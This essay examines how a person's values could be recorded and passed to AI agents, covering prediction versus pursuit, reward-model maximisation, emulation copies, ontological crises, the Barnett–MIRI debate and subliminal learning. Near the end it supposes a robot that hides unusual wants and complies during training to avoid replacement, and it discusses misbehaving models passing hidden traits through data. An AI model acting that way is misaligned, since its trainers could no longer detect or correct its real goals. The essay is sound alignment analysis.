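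The objection is a good reason to doubt the method until somebody tests it, but it doesn't show that the method would fail. To test it, someone could give the model a healthy volunteer's writing, have the volunteer answer 50 treatment questions, and compare how accurately the model, a relative, and the most common answers predict the volunteer's answers. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* says that research has yet to show whether AI does better or worse than surrogates.

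### Whether anyone has met the 2012 challenge

None of these studies produced the high-fidelity copy of one person's values about two things, in a non-degenerate case, that the proposer asked for. In most of them, each person answered many different questions once each, while the proposer wanted the same two options presented in many conditions.

The surrogate studies are close to the kind of test this definition needs. Each surrogate predicts whether one particular patient would choose treatment or no treatment as the illness and the chance of recovery vary. But 68 per cent accuracy is far short of what a high-fidelity copy of the patient's values should achieve, and nobody recorded what the surrogates knew, so the information behind their predictions isn't available to copy.

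The General Social Survey contains another close match. It asks whether abortion should be legal in seven circumstances, such as when the woman's health is in danger, when she is poor, or when she is unmarried. The GPT-4o simulations by Park and colleagues predicted between 79 and 92 per cent of the answers correctly, depending on the circumstance, or 88 to 96 per cent of the retest score, which adjusts for people's own consistency. Accuracy was highest for danger to the woman's health, but the correlation between predicted and actual answers was lowest there, at 0.27. Most participants probably gave the same answer to that question, so a simulation could get it right without knowing much about them. The scores combine all the participants, so we can't tell from them how often a simulation predicted all seven of a person's answers correctly.

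Predictive accuracy is harder to measure precisely for one person than across thousands, because one person can make only so many choices. If Ruth's file correctly predicts 80 of 100 held-out choices, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. That is precise enough to show that the file beats a predictor with 60 per cent accuracy, but not one with 75 per cent. Narrowing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,000 choices, and Ruth would get tired long before making that many.

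A smaller test would still be worth running. Someone could ask Ruth to choose between mulberries and blackberries in 100 conditions that vary the dish, the price, who she is with and how she is asked. They could repeat the questions two weeks later to find the noise ceiling, which is the limit that her own inconsistency puts on how well anyone could predict her answers. They could then write her file using half of the conditions and keep the other half for the test, including all conditions of certain kinds, such as gifts. Predictions from the file would have to be more accurate than her sister's guesses and than predictions based on her age or her most common answer.

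## Passing values to another agent

Suppose Ruth's file passes that test, and she gives it to a robot that will do her shopping. She might have any of three goals. The first is to *send* the robot a description of her values, which takes a second and loses nothing, since computers copy files exactly. The second is for the robot to *predict* her choices, which also depends on how well it can use the description. The third is for the robot to *pursue* what she values, so that it buys the berries she would want when nobody has told it to.

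As the optimist noted in 2012, predicting people doesn't require adopting their values. A burglar who has watched a house for a month can predict the family's movements very well without caring whether they are happy. People's resistance to having values installed in them therefore matters only if the goal is to get them to pursue those values.

### Two scores for one robot

A tester can keep prediction and pursuit apart by using every held-out choice twice. In one session, the tester asks the robot what Ruth would choose. In another, the tester puts the robot in the same situation, gives it no instruction to please Ruth, and records what it chooses. Suppose there are 100 held-out choices with two options each. The robot predicts Ruth correctly in 90 of them, but it chooses as she would in only 60. These totals limit how the two results can overlap:

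| | Robot chooses as Ruth would | Robot chooses differently | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot predicts Ruth correctly | 50 to 60 | 30 to 40 | 90 |
| Robot predicts Ruth wrongly | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The robot's score of 90 means it has enough information to predict Ruth well under the conditions in the test, provided that always guessing the most common answer would score lower. The score of 60 measures how often the robot's own choices agree with hers. If it had done what it expected her to do, it would have scored 90 both times. In at least 30 cases, it predicted her choice correctly and then chose something else, so telling it more about Ruth would not resolve most of their disagreements.

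Some of the 60 agreements may have nothing to do with the file. Coin flips would match Ruth's choices at least 60 times in about three tests out of a hundred. A robot with ordinary good sense would also agree with her fairly often, because most people, including Ruth, prefer fresh fruit to mouldy fruit. The tester therefore needs to know how the robot chose before it received the file. If the robot already matched her 58 times, the file has changed its behaviour very little.

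We can't tell from either score why the robot chose as it did. Suppose Ruth's lodger reads her file and starts making the same choices as her in 95 cases out of 100. He may have come to share her values, or he may want her to renew his lease. A tester could look at cases where Ruth will never find out what he chose, but a clever lodger might suspect a test. Even if he scored perfectly, we wouldn't know what he would do in conditions nobody has tried.

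Choosing as someone would is also different from serving them. Amir took the mulberries because he mistakenly thought they were tarter, so a robot that chose as he did would bring him the wrong fruit. The tester can add a session in which the robot chooses on the person's behalf, and score it by whether the person is glad of the choice after learning the facts. A robot might do very well in that session and still score 60 when choosing for itself. It would be a good shopping assistant as long as it kept following instructions.

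### What the receiver has to work out

Each way of recording Ruth's values leaves some of the work to whoever receives the record. A written statement is easy to send, but the receiver has to interpret it. "I like to be generous with guests" could mean offering them a second helping or a spare bedroom, and a receiver who interprets it correctly may still see no reason to be generous. A statement in a robot's instructions can guide what the robot does, but the robot may lose that guidance if the line is deleted.

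A list of past choices avoids vague words, but it reflects every mistake and every effect of price. A robot that learned to imitate Martin's record would score well on matching his choices, but it would order cake that he may wish he didn't eat. It would also have little information to guide it in a situation unlike any in the record.

A value profile states the pattern in a person's answers, so the receiver doesn't have to find it. Sorensen and his colleagues found that the best profiles kept most of the usable information in people's past answers, but they tested this with a program that only had to predict more answers. "Values honesty over tact" can be enough to predict how Ruth will reply to a survey. A robot that has to answer her neighbour's question about a new haircut also needs information on how much tact she would give up for honesty.

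A *reward model* turns a person's choices into something a machine can pursue. Developers show people pairs of results, ask which is better, and train a program to give higher scores to the preferred ones. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two cakes, a common formula puts the chance that Ruth prefers cake A at

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If options A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 50 per cent, and if A scores two points more, it is about 88 per cent. Developers can then train another system to produce whatever gets the highest score.

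That last step can turn a small error into a large one. Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 possible cakes. Ruth would rate 999 of them between 1 and 10, and the model scores each of these correctly. The remaining cake is inedible, but the model gives it 50. Of the 499,500 possible pairs of cakes, the model misranks only the 999 that include the inedible one, so it predicts Ruth's preference in 99.8 per cent of pairs. Yet a robot that bakes the highest-scoring cake will bake the inedible one every time. A test on randomly chosen pairs would probably miss the problem, because so few pairs include that cake.

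### Copying the whole mind

Someone who copied Ruth's whole mind would not need to decode her values or separate them from her knowledge. Robin Hanson doubted that anyone could easily separate the two. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considered what might happen if people could run human minds as software. Every copy of a saved mind would start with the same motives and loyalties. An employer could test one copy in staged situations and observe its software directly, then make any number of further copies with the same dispositions.

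The copies would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Shulman's remedy is to delete each one after a short time and replace it with a fresh copy of the saved mind. This would work smoothly only if the copies agreed to it, as a soldier might agree to die for her country if others like her could carry on her projects. He calls a group of such copies a *superorganism*, meaning related minds ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. A government could staff its army and police with billions of them and know that their loyalties would not drift. Shulman points out that such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

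Hanson described a drawback of this remedy in *Shulman On Superorgs*. Copies that stay in different jobs adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. An employer who keeps going back to one saved mind gets a worker who is good on average but may be much worse at each job than a specialist.

A fresh copy of Ruth should do about as well on the two scores as Ruth would if she answered the same questions again, because it chooses as she would and can predict her by noticing what it would choose. But copying her doesn't pass her values to the robot or the lodger. It creates a second Ruth and leaves the robot no more inclined than before to buy the right berries. It also doesn't produce a description that people could read to find out what Ruth cares about. They would have to ask the copy, just as they could have asked Ruth.

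### Values that mention the person who holds them

Suppose Ruth's file includes the sentence "I want the berries for myself." A robot that only predicts her preferences will have no trouble with it, because "I" refers to Ruth. But if the robot adopts the sentence word for word as its own goal, "I" refers to the robot, which will try to keep the berries from everyone, including Ruth.

The obvious correction is to replace "I" with "Ruth". "My mother", "here" and "next week" also need replacing, because their meanings depend on the speaker, the place or the date. The robot then wants Ruth to have the berries, which is what she would want from a shopping robot.

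The correction doesn't suit every purpose. Suppose the file also says "My children come first." A nanny who works for Ruth should put Ruth's children first. But if Ruth is trying to persuade a friend to live as she does, she wants the friend to put the friend's own children first, so "my" should stay. Both readings fit the sentence, so whoever passes on the value has to decide whether the receiver should serve Ruth or live as she does.

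Other values leave a helper with little to do. If Ruth wants to climb a mountain by herself, a robot that carries her to the top hasn't given her what she wants. The same goes for "I want to keep my promises". The robot can remind Ruth of a promise, but she hasn't kept it if the robot does what she promised for her.

Copies of a whole mind show this problem most clearly, because none of the words have been replaced. A commenter in the 2012 thread alluded to Calvin, the comic-strip boy who duplicates himself to get his chores done and finds that the duplicates are no keener on chores than he is. Under Hanson's post, another commenter observed that copies who all believe that the individual comes first would gain little from sharing that value, whereas copies who put the group's needs above their own lives could cooperate even if they disagreed about everything else.

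Suppose two copies of Ruth find one pint of berries, worth 10 to whichever of them eats it. If they quarrel, they spoil half the berries, and each has an even chance of getting the rest. A copy that cares only about itself expects 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 from quarrelling and nothing from giving way, so both copies quarrel. Before the copying, Ruth expected to become both of them and cared about them equally, so she would have preferred that one give way, for a total of 10, than that they quarrel, for a total of 5. Shulman concludes more generally that someone who cares equally about her future copies will want them to care equally about each other, even if she has never cared about anyone but her future selves. Ruth would therefore do better to change her selfish values before copying herself than to copy them faithfully.

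### When the receiver's concepts change

A goal is unclear if the concepts in it are unclear. An agent plans using a model of the world, or *ontology*, that specifies what kinds of thing exist and how they behave, and its goal may refer to things in that model. If the agent switches to a better model, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, and the agent has to give it one before it can plan. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies this problem, which it calls an *ontological crisis*.

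For example, suppose the robot's goal is to keep Ruth's bowl full of berries, and it learned the word "berry" from pictures of her breakfast. It then studies botany. To a botanist, bananas and tomatoes are berries, but mulberries and blackberries aren't. If the robot's goal still uses the word "berry" but with the botanist's definition, it will fill the bowl with tomatoes.

The robot could instead keep a list of the fruits it used to call berries, but the list would not cover a fruit it has never seen. A more flexible repair is to estimate how likely the robot would have been to call each thing a berry under its old concept, and to value the thing accordingly. Suppose a berry is worth 10 and anything else is worth 0. If the robot would have called a tayberry a berry with 95 per cent probability, a grape with 40 per cent and a banana with 0 per cent, their values are 9.5, 4 and 0. This keeps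 the tomatoes out of the bowl. But the old concept might also have applied to holly berries, which are poisonous, with 90 per cent probability. The repair preserves the robot's old goal, including its mistakes, so the robot would value holly berries highly even though Ruth never meant to include them.

De Blanc argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for getting through such a crisis, and considers why people might want to build agents that can have such crises. An agent that could never revise its model would avoid the crisis, but it would be stuck with whatever its designers believed when they built it. The pointers problem is closely related, because Ruth's wants refer to things in her own model of the world, which may not match either of the robot's models.

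A robot that only predicts what Ruth will do can discover its mistakes by watching her, but a robot pursuing a goal may not. If the first robot predicts that she will put tomatoes on her porridge, it will find out it was wrong when she makes breakfast. If the second has adopted "berries, as botanists define them" as its goal, it will count a bowl of tomatoes as a success. It will notice the mistake only if its goal gives some weight to Ruth's reaction.

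### Knowing what people value and caring about it

Much of the argument about whether AI systems will share human values concerns the difference between predicting what people want and pursuing it. Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, described a genie that knows exactly what people mean by a wish but doesn't care. He was answering people who thought that an AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers wanted, and would therefore do it.

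Bensinger replies that programmers have to write the first version's goals before either they or the program fully understands human values. As the program improves itself, it keeps those goals, because it judges every change by them. It may eventually understand what the programmers meant, and even predict that they will regret what they wrote, but its goals give it no reason to act on that knowledge. Adding the instruction "adopt the right values once you are clever enough" doesn't help, since somebody still has to write code that specifies which values are right.

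MIRI's 2017 research agenda compared this with human evolution. People understand natural selection without adopting its "purpose". They have learned that it made sex pleasurable because sex leads to reproduction, but they did not conclude that contraceptives were abhorrent.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that language models should change some minds at MIRI. He agreed that MIRI had never expected a very intelligent AI to misunderstand human values, but he thought its researchers had expected difficulty with what he called the *value identification problem*. Solving it means producing an explicit function that people can consult about any outcome, and whose judgements match those of an ordinary person fairly well. An AI that understands human values doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because it might lie about them or stay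 silent.

Barnett's evidence was that GPT-4, then a new model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people intended rather than what they literally said. He contrasted this with a 2017 talk by Nate Soares of MIRI, who used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Mickey tells the broom to fill a cauldron, and it floods the room. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks. He concluded that specifying human values had turned out easier than MIRI had suggested, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

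Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict which outcomes people would approve of. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because somebody has to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and getting it into the AI's predictions doesn't achieve that. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he wasn't making the claim Yudkowsky was replying to.

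Another commenter simplified Barnett's claim to say that specifying human values once seemed to require a very long program, but can now be done with one line that asks GPT what is good. A critic objected that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the alignment problem. A defender of Barnett replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model inside an AI system could have access to everything the system is considering. This seems a fair argument that the model is more convenient to consult, but it doesn't explain why the system would act on the model's answer.

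One reason to expect pursuit to be harder than prediction is that evidence can correct false beliefs but not unusual wants, as with the bowl of tomatoes. If a robot wants to fill Ruth's kitchen with spoons, no fact about kitchens would show that want to be mistaken. However, trainers can penalise bad choices as readily as bad predictions, so a robot in training would soon learn to stop buying spoons. But a robot that wanted spoons, and expected its trainers to replace it if it bought them, would also buy berries until the training ended. As in the lodger's case, trainers could not use more training of the same kind to distinguish this robot from one that cared about Ruth's breakfast.

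Some people who replied to Barnett doubted that current models have clearly separate parts for predicting and wanting. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Stephen McAleese observed that developers build a reward model from a language model, so the reward model can use what the language model has learned about people to score outcomes. Vojta Kovarik granted that language models already care about people's preferences in some sense, but he thought the problem was to make powerful systems care *robustly*, meaning they have no competing aims, apply the values correctly in new situations, and keep to them when trying much harder to get results. He said he would change his mind if developers could make models that users can't trick into breaking their rules, without relying on separate filters.

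Barnett's distinction is useful because a judge that people can question is more valuable than private understanding. GPT-4 was good evidence that the robot's 90 was achievable. Its helpful behaviour was also some evidence about the 60, but only for ordinary conversations, where nobody was pushing it to get the highest possible score. The evidence leaves Kovarik's conditions most uncertain because, as the inedible cake shows, a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person could still be bad to maximise.

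An AI system might not have to share people's goals to be safe. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the most important motivations are those that lead a system to reject harmful or disobedient actions, whatever long-term outcomes it cares about. These motivations need not resemble human ones, as long as they produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations the system actually meets. A shopping robot that never steals, lies or resists being switched off could be safe without caring about Ruth's breakfast. Someone concerned only with safety therefore has a smaller task, but completing it doesn't pass on Ruth's values.

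### Steering a model with a value profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured how far information about a person's values changes what a language model writes for them. They took questionnaire results that scored 959 Americans on 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's theory, and chose the 152 profiles that differed most from one another. They then had a language model write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict, and tested how well the replies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched each profile.

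Their best methods select values from the profile for each request. They multiply each value's importance to the user, relative to the user's other values, by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). Suppose Ruth asks whether to leave a steady job to help her sister open a café. Caring for people close to her scores 1.2 in her profile and has a relevance of 0.5, giving 0.6. Security scores 0.8 and has a relevance of 1, giving 0.8. Achievement scores −0.9 and has a relevance of 1, giving −0.9. The model is then told to emphasise security and caring, which have the two highest results, and to give achievement less weight.

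The researchers tried putting these instructions in the prompt. They also tried *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it writes, and *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it trains a small set of extra weights without changing the original ones. Another language model rated the values expressed in each reply. The correlation in the table is between the ranking of the relevant values in the reply and the user's ranking. A separate model rated the logic of the replies from 1 to 5.

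| What the model received | Correlation with the user's values | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.95 |
| The whole profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| The selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Activation steering | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| Activation steering and selected values | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| LoRA and selected values | 0.522 | 3.41 |

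Demographics made almost no difference. The selected values worked better than the whole profile, even though the profile contains more information about the user. Evidently, a receiver that has all the information it needs can still do better when something else selects the relevant part.

Human readers noticed a much smaller change than these correlations might suggest. When 51 people rated how strongly replies expressed particular values, on a scale from 1 to 6, the selected values averaged 4.44 in ordinary replies and 4.62 when the prompt included those values. This test didn't include LoRA, which had a larger effect on the automatic ratings. Readers also rated the logic of replies that combined LoRA with the prompt higher than the automatic judge did, giving them 3.88.

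The model was harder to steer towards some values than others. With LoRA and the selected values together, the correlation ranged from 0.41 to 0.61 depending on which value the user put first, and it tended to be low for people who care most about power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model's default leaning towards caution and concern for others makes it harder to steer towards these values. If so, part of the apparent success with other users comes from the model's defaults already matching their values.

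The LoRA results are also a modest test of whether training on a stated value carries over to new cases. The researchers trained a separate set of weights for each value, using pairs of replies in which one expresses the value as Schwartz's theory defines it and the other doesn't. On scenarios held out of the training, LoRA alone raised the correlation from 0.131 to 0.377. But the same procedure generated all the scenarios, so the held-out ones were similar to the training ones. The improvement doesn't show that the training would work in a negotiation or a long shopping trip, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the results may not extend to the full variety of real requests.

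Their stated goal was "not to predict user choices" but to have the replies express the user's priorities. Expressing priorities also falls short of pursuing them. A reply to Ruth could match her profile perfectly, with warm words about security and her sister, and still recommend the option she would refuse. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice that fits someone's values is likely to be more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to sell Ruth things. The optimist said that people reject other people's values as attempts at manipulation, but they might find it harder to spot an attempt that appeals to their own values.

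### Traits that pass through numbers

Language models can also pick up preferences that nobody described to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that favoured owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers trained a "student" model on the numbers, and the student began to favour owls too, although a person reading "845, 778, 982" would learn nothing about owls.

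The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and reports the effect even after the researchers removed references to the trait from the data. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits* reports that students named owls over 60 per cent of the time after training, against a baseline of about 12 per cent. Like numbers, computer code and simple mathematical working could carry traits. A teacher that behaved badly in many different ways could also pass on its traits through data, which is more worrying than passing on a preference for owls.

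The student adopted a preference that its training data never stated, which is almost the reverse of the sentence about mulberries. The teacher and the student were versions of the same model, for example both GPT-4.1, so the numbers may pass on the trait only between similar models. Nature Asia reports that the researchers consider the mechanism unclear and acknowledge that they tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees. A person's way of weighing honesty against kindness may not pass through a list of numbers as easily.

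It is also uncertain how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, the same low-compute fine-tuning method that Poole and Jahanbakhsh used. If so, the effect depends on how the students are trained as well as on the data. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it can't directly explain why Cloud and his colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models. They also found it in an open Qwen model, and other researchers have found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

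If the effect is real in even some kinds of training, reading the training data isn't enough to tell which values a model will learn from it. Suppose Ruth's robot learns to shop from examples that another robot wrote, and every example is about fruit. A tester should compare the choices Ruth's robot makes before and after training, using situations the examples never mention, such as whether it tells Ruth when it has broken a plate.
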